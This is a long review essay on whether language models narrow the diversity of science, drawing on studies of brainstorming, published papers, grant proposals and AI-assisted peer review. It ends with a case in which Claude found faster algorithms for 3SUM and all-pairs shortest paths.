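Some ways of using a model preserve or increase variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people came up with an idea and then refined it with a model. When the model asked questions instead of making suggestions, the refined ideas were more diverse as a group than the initial ones. A question such as "Who would use this?" has a different answer for each idea, so it can lead people to develop their ideas in different directions. This fits the simulations in which personalised advice did less harm than general advice. It may also explain why questions worked better here than strategies did in the study by Kumar and colleagues, where everyone received strategies based on the same brainstorming technique.

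A model's suggestions narrowed the range of ideas when people listed uses for objects, but ideas stayed diverse in a follow-up experiment about new products. *Partnering with Generative AI* suggests that people inventing a product first have to identify a real need, and then treat suggestions as inspiration. Scientists also start from a need, or at least from something they can't explain, and those in different laboratories notice different things.

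None of the experiments described here tested working scientists on their own research problems. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and they spent minutes on assigned tasks. Scientists know far more about their subjects and can spend months on an idea, which gives them more chances to depart from a model's suggestion. The most creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment gained little from AI, and experts may likewise find less in its suggestions worth adopting.

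In one respect, though, the experiments may underestimate the effect on science. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most of them a person led the work and the model assisted. A scientist who hands a question to a coding agent and returns to a finished analysis has fewer chances to make the small revisions that restored much of the variety in Jo and Raghavan's trials.

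## The published record: have topics narrowed?

Published papers show what working scientists chose to study, which experiments on brainstorming and story writing can't. But scientists were not randomly assigned to use language models, so users and non-users may differ in other ways. Papers also appear late, so a clinical trial published in 2024 may answer a question that researchers chose in 2019. So far, the published record is therefore better evidence of how language models have changed writing and citation than of how they have changed what scientists study.

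### Four decades of AI papers

The 4.63% fall in the range of topics, mentioned earlier, comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a 2026 Nature article by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, because they wanted to study scientists who apply them.

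To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a small language model on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify the rest. Three experts labelled each of 1,320 papers and agreed almost completely. Against these labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and flagged no others. It found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

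Most of these papers have nothing to do with chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. Large language models were also among the top fifteen, but Hao and colleagues describe their analysis of the years since 2023 as preliminary. A geologist who asked ChatGPT what to study would count as a non-user if the paper's title and abstract didn't mention it. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots narrow research, but it is better evidence about Messeri and Crockett's monoculture of knowing, the drift towards research that suits AI tools.

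Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who became project leaders did so after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for non-users. Their teams were smaller, with two junior scientists on average instead of nearly three. If AI is doing work that junior scientists used to do, fewer people with different backgrounds will shape each project. That would be close to what Messeri and Crockett mean by a monoculture of knowers.

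Part of the gap in output may arise because scientists who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. If AI papers were distributed at random, someone with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of having written at least one, compared with 1.5% for someone with two papers. Scientists with an AI paper would then be more productive on average even if AI had not helped them. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains among scientists with similar early careers, but say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

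### What the 4.63% measures

To compare topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and found the average position, or centre, of the sample. They then measured the distance from the centre to the paper farthest from it, which they call the knowledge extent:

KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the centre. They did the same for 1,000 other papers from the field and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median was 4.63% lower for AI papers. It was lower in all six fields, and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller subfields. AI papers were also spread less evenly across topics.

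The figure measures a distance, so it does not mean that one topic in twenty-two has disappeared. It also compares AI papers with other papers rather than tracking science as a whole. As with the proposals in *IdeaTaste*, a compact group of new papers narrows the overall range only if it replaces more varied work.

Papers that share any method are also likely to lie close together. Papers that use electron microscopes describe them, and papers that use neural networks mention training data and accuracy. Comparing AI with another popular technique would show whether AI narrows research more than that technique does.

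### Why AI papers cluster where data are plentiful

Hao and colleagues also asked why scientists adopt AI for some topics and not others. The amount of available data seemed to matter much more than a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, which made little difference.

AI papers could come to cover a narrower range of topics than other papers in two ways. Biologists who study the human genome, which has huge public databases, might take up AI while those who study a rare fungus do not. If both groups keep their subjects, AI papers will cover a narrower range even though nobody has changed topic. Alternatively, the fungus specialists might switch to the genome because AI makes it easier to publish there, which would shrink the range of research. This second explanation is plausible, since a scientist who sees colleagues collect several times as many citations has a reason to switch.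 A comparison of AI papers with other papers would look much the same in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by following individual scientists from before they adopted AI until some years afterwards.

Chatbots may draw researchers towards data-rich topics less strongly than older AI tools do. A neural network that diagnoses skin cancer needs thousands of labelled photographs, but a historian of medicine with only a dozen letters can discuss them with Claude. However, data analysis makes up a large share of scientists' use of Claude and Gemini, and coding agents make it much faster. If that affects what people choose to study, language models could reinforce the move towards data-rich topics that older AI tools began.

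### Fewer links between later papers

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same study cite one another. The share of pairs in which one paper cites the other, which they call follow-on engagement, was 22% lower when the original study used AI. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which people do overlapping work without building on one another's.

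A more favourable explanation for the low engagement is that a method may be spreading to distant fields. An astronomer and a cancer specialist who borrow the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cited a given AI study covered a range 3.46% wider than those that cited a non-AI study.

The evidence for duplicated work is weak. To show overlap, Hao and colleagues point out that among papers citing the same work, the closest pairs with no citation between them were 77% closer than the closest pairs in which one cited the other. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, which gave more chances for a very close match. A preprint and its journal version, if the database listed them separately, would also be nearly identical without citing each other. The typical pair without a citation was 18% farther apart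 than the typical pair with one.

The evidence that attention is concentrated is stronger. Researchers often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few papers get nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest.

### Detecting language models by vocabulary

Few scientists disclose whether a chatbot helped write their papers, so researchers look for traces in the wording. A team led by Dmitry Kobak of the University of Tübingen examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010 and found a sudden change in vocabulary, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The article writing style of ChatGPT*. The team estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of one year's abstracts, or about 200,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT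 drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers. It tested whether the trend in the use of each of 14,484 common words changed after 2022. The use of 796 words surged, among them "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, among them "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. The best known of these is "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025 as developers updated their models and people learned to recognise it. Studies that identify language model users by their wording will therefore need constant revision.

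The changes were largest in computer science and hardly visible in mathematics. They also had little effect on overall vocabulary. The variety of words within a 50-word stretch showed no significant break after 2022 in any of the five disciplines, and scientific terms made up a growing share of each paper's vocabulary throughout the period. Computer science papers did become more alike in layout. The share that followed a standard order of seven sections rose from 1% in 2015 to 19% in 2025, but that trend began well before ChatGPT. Many scientists now use the same few hundred fashionable words, but this is little evidence of whether they study the same things.

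### More papers and less famous references

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the wording of abstracts to estimate when individual scientists began writing with a language model. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in word choice to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted a scientist as an adopter from their first flagged abstract onwards, and compared changes in adopters' work with changes in the work of similar scientists who had not adopted a model.

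Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to that of non-adopters. These figures exclude papers in the core areas of AI research, where output was growing fast anyway, but they may still be too high. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that a scientist can be counted as an adopter only after posting a paper, so the recorded date of adoption is likely to fall in a productive period.

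The increase was generally larger for scientists who probably face a language barrier. On bioRxiv, it was 89% for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern supports Amano and colleagues' hope that language models will help more people take part in science. Wider participation could bring new questions into a field, but the study measured only how many papers these scientists wrote, not whether they asked different questions from everyone else.

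Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished prose is no longer a sign of good research. Longer sentences and words went with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without a language model, but a lower chance for papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge by the writing will rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would make it harder for newcomers to be heard, even if they bring new questions.

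The findings on reading are more encouraging. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing with visits from Google, before and after the change. Afterwards, people who arrived from Bing opened books 26% more often than expected from the comparison with Google. The papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

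Adopters' reference lists changed in the same direction. Adopters cited 12% more books, and the typical work they cited was about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations. That fall in citations was 4.3% on arXiv but less than 1% on the other two archives, and the fall on SSRN could be due to chance. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real, so invented references don't affect these figures.

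These results seem to conflict with tests in which models recommended famous papers. But Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o recall papers from memory, whereas Bing's chatbot searches the web, and scientists decide which of its suggestions to use. Some adopters may also have used a model only to polish their prose. Still, the results count against the prediction that scientists with chatbots will cite only famous papers.

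These findings are weaker evidence that the community now reads more widely. New papers have had less time to collect citations, so "newer" and "less cited" are partly the same finding. More importantly, none of these measures compares one scientist's references with another's. If a thousand biologists replaced various old classics with the same recent preprint, their references would become newer and less cited, but also more alike. The data also predate reasoning models and agents that search the literature on their own.

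### Average diversity in five disciplines

Bekkerman and colleagues measured diversity across whole communities, using papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. For each paper, they counted scientific terms and calculated each term's share of the total.

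They compared these shares using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of terms in two papers and M is the average of the two, the distance is

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)]),

where each sum covers all the terms t that the paper uses. Papers with identical shares have a distance of 0, and papers with no terms in common have a distance of 1. Suppose that one paper mentions only "lithium" and "electrolyte", equally often, and another mentions only "sodium" and "electrolyte". They have half their terms in common, and the distance between them is 0.71.

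For each discipline and year, Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers. Two random papers rarely share much vocabulary, so the averages were about 0.98 and changed by less than 0.002 a year. The table gives the changes in thousandths. Its last column shows the largest drop in diversity by 2025, beyond what the earlier trend predicted, that the analysis could not rule out.

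| | Yearly change up to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 | Extra fall by 2025 that the analysis can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 | None |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 | None |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 | 2.98 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 | 4.41 |

Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. The decline slowed slightly after 2022.

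Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence so far of the paradox Hao and colleagues described, in which AI helps individual scientists at the expense of science as a whole. But the two studies can both be right. In the data used by Hao and colleagues, only about one in 18,000 random pairs of papers would consist of two AI papers, so AI papers could be much more alike than the rest without visibly changing the average for a discipline.

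### How an average can hide convergence

For the same reason, an average across a discipline can miss convergence within a speciality. Suppose that physics consisted of 1,000 specialities of equal size. Two random papers would come from the same speciality only 0.1% of the time. If language models reduced the average distance between papers within each speciality from 0.9 to 0.7, the average across physics would fall by only 0.0002. That is about a third of the smallest extra fall that the analysis could have ruled out in physics. Yet the worry about shared advice applies most directly within specialities, because two people who study superconductors are much more likely to ask a model the same question than a superconductor specialist and an astronomer are.

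The average distance between papers can also fall when nothing has changed within specialities. If half of all computer scientists moved into one area, random pairs of papers would share more terms even if the work in that area was as varied as ever. Papers that disagree can also be close together, because a paper claiming that a drug prevents migraines uses nearly the same terms as a paper denying it. To test the argument about language models, researchers would need to compare the hypotheses, as well as the terms, of papers on the same problem.

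### Medicine after 2022

In the health and life sciences, diversity at first appeared to fall much faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues then found that many of the terms papers had begun to share came from standard publishing text, such as licences, declarations of competing interests and lists of what each author had done. Journals have been making these sections more uniform, so a paper on asthma and a paper on bowel cancer can look more alike because both end with the same licence. Removing 105 standard phrases eliminated most of the decline. The table shows the figures after this correction.

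Some decline remained in the health sciences, where one statistical test favoured a faster fall after 2022 by about seven to one. Bekkerman and colleagues advise against reading this as a lasting change, because the evidence disappeared when they left out 2025. They also suspect that their filter missed some standard phrases.

But any effect of language models on topics would be easiest to see in 2025, the latest year in the data, because medical research takes a long time to reach print. When Bekkerman and colleagues moved the possible turning point from 2022 to 2023, the faster decline in the health sciences became statistically significant. They attribute this to publication delays. That explanation is reasonable, but we would also expect a delayed effect if language models had begun to influence medical research. It is too early to tell with only three years of data since ChatGPT's release.

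Bao and colleagues also found signs of narrowing in medical abstracts. Besides surveying scientists about hypotheses, they analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They used software to check every sentence of each abstract for null statements, which report or predict no effect, no difference or no relationship. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained none. The share without null statements had been falling, perhaps because of campaigns for more open and reliable research, but it rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT's release, and more so in medicine.

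A missing null statement may mean that scientists are testing fewer ideas that might fail, or only that they mention failures less often. Bao and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that language models remove these statements when polishing text. They had a model polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, and the share of null statements stayed the same. But they had excluded arXiv from their survey partly because most of its papers do not test hypotheses in the usual sense, so the result may not carry over to clinical trials. Drafting also leaves more of the content to the model than polishing does. A doctor who gives a model a page of results and asks for an abstract may get one that leaves out whatever didn't work.

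Bao and colleagues also used embeddings to treat each field as a circle, with a radius equal to the average distance of its papers from the centre. This average is less sensitive to a single unusual paper than the maximum distance that Hao and colleagues used. After 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. The radius for medicine grew briefly and then shrank. The covid pandemic complicates any such comparison, because a large part of medical research shifted to one disease and then moved away from it.

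The standard text that distorted the first analysis by Bekkerman and colleagues is unlikely to explain this result. Licences and lists of contributors usually appear outside the abstract, although some databases keep a copyright line at the end of it. Other formatting changes could have had an effect, such as more journals requiring fixed headings in abstracts. If language models rewrote many abstracts in the same style, their embeddings might also be closer together even though their subjects were as varied as before. The embedding model learned partly from citations, so it probably responds more to subject than to style, but the polishing test covered only null statements. Researchers could test the effect of style by polishing a set of old medical abstracts and checking whether the radius shrinks.

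Medicine therefore shows slight signs of narrowing in both full texts and abstracts. Neither study separated people who used language models from those who did not, so neither can show that the models caused the narrowing. The share of medical papers that study or use AI has also been growing since before ChatGPT, and that growth alone could make the field's papers more similar.

### Computer science: research about AI

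Computer science shows the clearest narrowing, but it is the hardest field to interpret because AI is both a tool and a subject of research there. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each year's papers were spread over those keywords. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

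The growth of the field can't easily explain the change, because computer science also grew enormously while the coefficient was flat. Chatbots can't have started it either, because ChatGPT came out five years after it began. Bekkerman and colleagues also found that the decline began early, and their lists of common terms show the field moving toward language models. "Language model" rose from 970th place in 2015 to 28th in 2025, and "large language models" rose from outside the top thousand to 21st.

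Crowding into a successful subject is different from convergence caused by a shared adviser. A robotics researcher who starts to study language models because the jobs and funding are there adds to the concentration on that subject without asking a chatbot for advice. A theorist could also take every research question from ChatGPT and still work on theory. Breakthroughs that don't involve AI can attract many researchers too. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of taking pictures of frozen molecules.

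They also report that 54% of the 918,862 moves between AI, systems research and theory ended in AI. This is weaker evidence of a shift towards AI than it sounds, because they assigned each researcher to the area in which that person had published most that year. Someone who alternated between AI and systems papers from year to year would make half of their moves into AI without really changing direction. Still, AI gained more people than it lost in every year they studied.

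Lu and colleagues argue that this concentration threatens later progress, the fifth claim in the chain. A field that abandons every approach except the winning one may have nothing left to build the next one from. Deep learning, which now dominates AI, was a minority interest for decades. To test their claim, they treated each noun that appeared regularly in papers as an idea. New nouns became more common after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017, and then less common. The number of nouns in use eventually fell below the level that the researchers' growth curves predicted, and it fell further after the second breakthrough than after the first.

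Lu and colleagues found similar results when they counted phrases, but vocabulary is an uncertain measure of progress. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, and a field can advance quickly while using the same terms. Lu and colleagues also say that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion. There is good evidence that computer scientists have crowded into AI, but only weak evidence so far that this has slowed their progress.

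## Grant proposals and peer review: does selection reward similarity?

Many projects go ahead only if a funder pays for them, and a small preference among funders can greatly change what scientists study. Suppose half the proposals in a field are conventional and half are unusual, and a funder accepts 17% of the conventional ones and 13% of the unusual ones. Conventional projects then make up 57% of those funded. If applicants in each later round copy the mix that was last funded, and the funder's preference stays the same, that share rises to 63% in the second round and 79% by the fifth.

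Language models could start this process if they make proposals more conventional and reviewers like the result. They could also contribute if reviewers rely on the models' ratings and those ratings favour some kinds of work over others.

### Model use and similarity in American grants

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most areas of basic research, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Two large universities gave them about 1,600 confidential NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals with start dates from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones, which outsiders almost never see. They also used the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from the same years.

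To estimate how much of an abstract came from a language model, they relied on word choice, as Kusumegi and colleagues had. GPT-3.5 rewrote 6,000 abstracts from each agency's 2021 awards, and the team looked for the mixture of original and rewritten sentences that best matched later abstracts:

P(sentence) = (1 − s) H(sentence) + s M(sentence),

where H is the sentence's probability in human text, M is its probability in rewritten text, and s is the estimated share of sentences that a model has modified. If "crucial" appeared in 1% of human sentences, 6% of rewritten ones and 2% of the sentences in a new batch, that word alone would put s at 20%. The real estimate combines many words.

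The estimated share rose sharply from 2023. Some abstracts showed almost no sign of a model, while the rest clustered around a share of roughly 10–15%. The method detects only wording, so it can't show where an idea came from.

Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's distinctiveness as its average semantic distance from all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 to 100. A low rank means a project lies near the centre of what the agency funds, though it need not resemble any single earlier project.

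Scientists who like chatbots may work in more crowded fields than others, or have less experience of writing grants. The team therefore compared each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist, and adjusted for the year, the field and the amount of money. These are the differences between low and high model use (the 25th and 75th percentiles):

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
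| Chance that a proposal succeeds | No significant difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from an award so far | No significant difference | About 5% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The fall in distinctiveness is modest. A project at the 50th percentile for distinctiveness would drop to about the 45th. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern, so it was present before reviewers made their choices.

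The ranks compare projects from the same year, so their average can't fall even if all the projects become more similar. The study therefore shows that proposals with more signs of language model use lie nearer the centre than others, but not that either agency's whole portfolio has narrowed.

### Could standard wording explain the result?

A model might make an unchanged idea look more conventional by describing it in standard language. Qian and colleagues tested this with the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The rewriting changed the wording a great deal but barely changed the average distance from the previous year's grants, so polishing alone probably doesn't explain the fall in distinctiveness.

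Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* goes further and concludes that the convergence "is happening at the level of ideas", but the test does not establish that. GPT-3.5 worked from a complete abstract, whereas a scientist may give a model rough notes, and the resulting draft may omit an odd detail or add a fashionable reason for the work. The framing could therefore become more conventional even if the planned experiments stayed the same.

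Another of the team's results fits this explanation. Proposals with more model use were no further from the same scientist's earlier proposals than those with less. If model use were leading scientists to change fields, for example from rare fungi to the human genome, that distance should have grown. Model use is probably associated with small shifts within a scientist's usual line of work, such as presenting a rare fungus as a way to understand drug resistance.

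The wording test also can't show that the models caused the shift. Qian and colleagues point out that scientists may rely on a model more when a project is already safe and routine. Comparing proposals by the same scientist does not remove this problem, because one person can use ChatGPT for a routine proposal and not for an adventurous one. The detector might also misclassify the normal vocabulary of popular subjects as a model's. Applying it to proposals from before ChatGPT would test this, since chatbots could not have caused any link between its results and distinctiveness in those years.

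The result also depends somewhat on the detector. When the team rebuilt it with Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest the Gemini model was too recent to match the text scientists were producing in 2023, when most of them used ChatGPT. That is plausible, and detectors based on Claude and Llama gave results broadly similar to the original.

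### Did NIH reward similarity?

An advantage of four percentage points is large when most proposals fail. About 20% of NIH proposals succeeded in recent years, but only about 13% did in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a post on the biomedical research blog DrugMonkey (2026). At those rates, four points would be between a fifth and a third of a typical applicant's chance.

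However, the advantage is less certain than the distinctiveness result. It was statistically significant only when Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same scientist. Without that adjustment, the link was about a third as strong. One possible reason is that the scientists who used models most already had a lower success rate. Another is that people use models more when they revise a rejected proposal, which may then succeed because of the reviewers' comments. The main analysis also counts a proposal separately for each of its investigators and fields, which turned 1,783 proposals into 5,632 observations. Investigators on the same proposal share its outcome, so the evidence may be weaker than 5,632 independent observations would provide.

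The contrast between the agencies is also uncertain. The NSF estimate is too imprecise to rule out an advantage as large as the one at NIH, and the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant. The contrast in numbers of papers is clearer and remained when the team looked only at biomedical and clinical research.

Even if models do help proposals succeed at NIH, reviewers may be rewarding clearer writing rather than similarity. Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team can only speculate, but that reviewers may prefer incremental projects that look easy to carry out and likely to produce several papers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare conventional and unusual proposals that show equal signs of model use. If the conventional ones still succeeded more often, similarity would be the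 more likely reason.

The extra NIH papers brought no detectable increase in highly cited ones. This fits the worry that models help with ordinary projects more than with breakthroughs, but the study covers only the first year or two of each grant. Only about a third of NIH grants that began in 2011 had produced half of their eventual papers within two years, and important work may take longer than most.

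### When models judge research

Many reviewers already use language models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, every paper in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

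Bao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research to rate the hypotheses in their survey, using the same instructions and nine-point scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

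Such bunching of scores matters when funding is limited. If a model rates most proposals between 6 and 7, a half-point bonus for familiar phrasing could move a proposal ahead of a large share of the others. The same bonus would matter much less if scores were spread from 1 to 9.

Two of the models also rated the novelty of the scientists' hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20. Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in their expert ratings, and warn that a model rating hypotheses may agree with the model that wrote them because both were trained on similar text and share biases. But human reviewers also rated a model's ideas as more novel in the experiment by Si and colleagues, so the preference may not be entirely a mistake. The preference could still narrow research, because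 ideas that each look original can be very similar to one another.

Human judgement is a noisy standard too. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of submissions to 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A model they trained on scientists' ratings correctly predicted, in 69% of cases, which of two biology hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training can make models better judges. But the trained model reproduces scientists' current taste, so it would need retraining as a field's taste changed.

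At real conferences, reviews written with a model's help also differ from those written without it. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. On average, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The larger increase for model-assisted papers could reflect favouritism, or it could arise because model-assisted reviews keep scores within a narrower range, since those papers had lower ratings overall. For example, a reviewer who moves every score halfway towards 7 raises a 6 to 6.5 and a 5 to 6, whoever wrote the papers. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), a study of reviews from two AI conferences, concluded that model assistance altered the structure and focus of reviews without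 directly changing the outcome.

### Better reviews may still be more alike

The quality of AI reviews is no longer a strong argument against using them. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), AI reviews of journal articles outperformed unusually good reviews by paid experts on every measure the two researchers could construct. They also describe two other comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who weren't told which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

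Even a language model that reviews proposals and papers well can narrow research if every funder and editor consults it. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 20% chance of persuading any one funder, and its author applies to five. If the funders judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67%. If all five follow the same model's verdict, the chance stays at 20%. Disagreement between human reviewers frustrates applicants, but it means that an idea most experts dislike has more than one chance of being accepted.

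Language models are not yet a close substitute for grant reviewers, at least in one study of British data. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) used six freely available models to score 2,267 applications to two research councils. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the reviewers' correlation with one another (0.24). Its correlation with members of the final funding panels was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

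Yusuf suggests that models could replace one human reviewer or help identify the weakest applications for early rejection. Early rejection could be risky for unusual work, because a proposal that a model wrongly scored low might never reach an expert who would see its value. Before using a model this way, a funder could test it on past applications and check whether it would have rejected any that panels judged original.

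### What funders' rules cover

American funders have responded with rules about originality, honesty and confidentiality. NIH (2026) does not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, though it accepts limited help. It also allows each lead investigator only six applications a year, partly because people are generating more of them with AI, and forbids reviewers to use generative AI for their critiques. NSF encourages but does not require applicants to disclose how they used generative AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The AI-detection company GPTZero reports in *NIH vs AI* that NSF treats uploading a proposal or review to an open AI system as public disclosure.

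None of these rules directly protects variety. A scientist can take an idea from a chatbot and write the proposal alone, leaving nothing for a detector to find. The NIH ban on AI critiques may help indirectly, by keeping reviewers' judgements independent of a shared model, but only if reviewers obey it.

The volume of applications may also make it harder for unusual proposals to get funded. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding round, already above the record of 33,640. Because of this volume, most review meetings will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. A reviewer who admires an unusual proposal will have fewer chances to persuade colleagues. NIH staff can still fund applications from the middle third without a discussion, so the effect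 on variety will depend partly on which ones they choose.

### Paying for questions that are not ready

Funders can favour conventional work even when no one uses AI. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two imaginary projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. The other concerns a widely used English-language system and has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, past neglect of the smaller language will lead to more neglect. A chatbot can improve the wording of the application but can't supply the missing dataset.

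Trattner and LaRosa want funders and universities to support worthwhile questions that can't yet produce a competitive application, but they haven't tested this proposal. A funder could test it by offering this support to randomly chosen eligible applicants, then comparing how many of each group's questions later won full grants and what the projects found. It could also use the distance measure from Qian and colleagues to see whether its portfolio had widened. Distance would be a poor basis for choosing individual projects, since a proposal can be far from everything else because it is a bad idea.

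## Case reports: what discoveries made with AI show

In controlled tests, language models' research ideas are less varied than people's, but those tests mostly measure averages. Science also depends on exceptional ideas, so it matters what a model can produce at its best. In 2026, AI systems produced new results in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how fast. Those results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the worry, that a language model can only return the conventional idea because it learns to predict common text.

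### An assumption that turned out to be false

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map, which takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and researchers came to rely on the assumption that nobody ever would.

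*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Any reduction in the exponents was enough, because the assumptions were that they could not fall at all. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would cut the steps by less than 2%, and in practice the method's huge overhead would wipe out that saving.

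Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm while working on a different task. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session was 16 million tokens long, about 12 million words, with no human input.

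The algorithm finds triangles, sets of three connected points, in a certain kind of network. This reduces to computing selected entries in the product of two tables of numbers. A method from 1982 computes every entry by splitting the work into smaller and smaller pieces, and Claude's algorithm skips the pieces that aren't needed for the selected entries. Computer scientists had already proved that a fast way to find such triangles would lead to faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used those proofs to turn the new algorithm into faster methods for dozens of problems.

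An expert could have thought of the model's starting idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. But the result overturned a belief that much of the field shared, which one would not expect from a system that only repeats the consensus.

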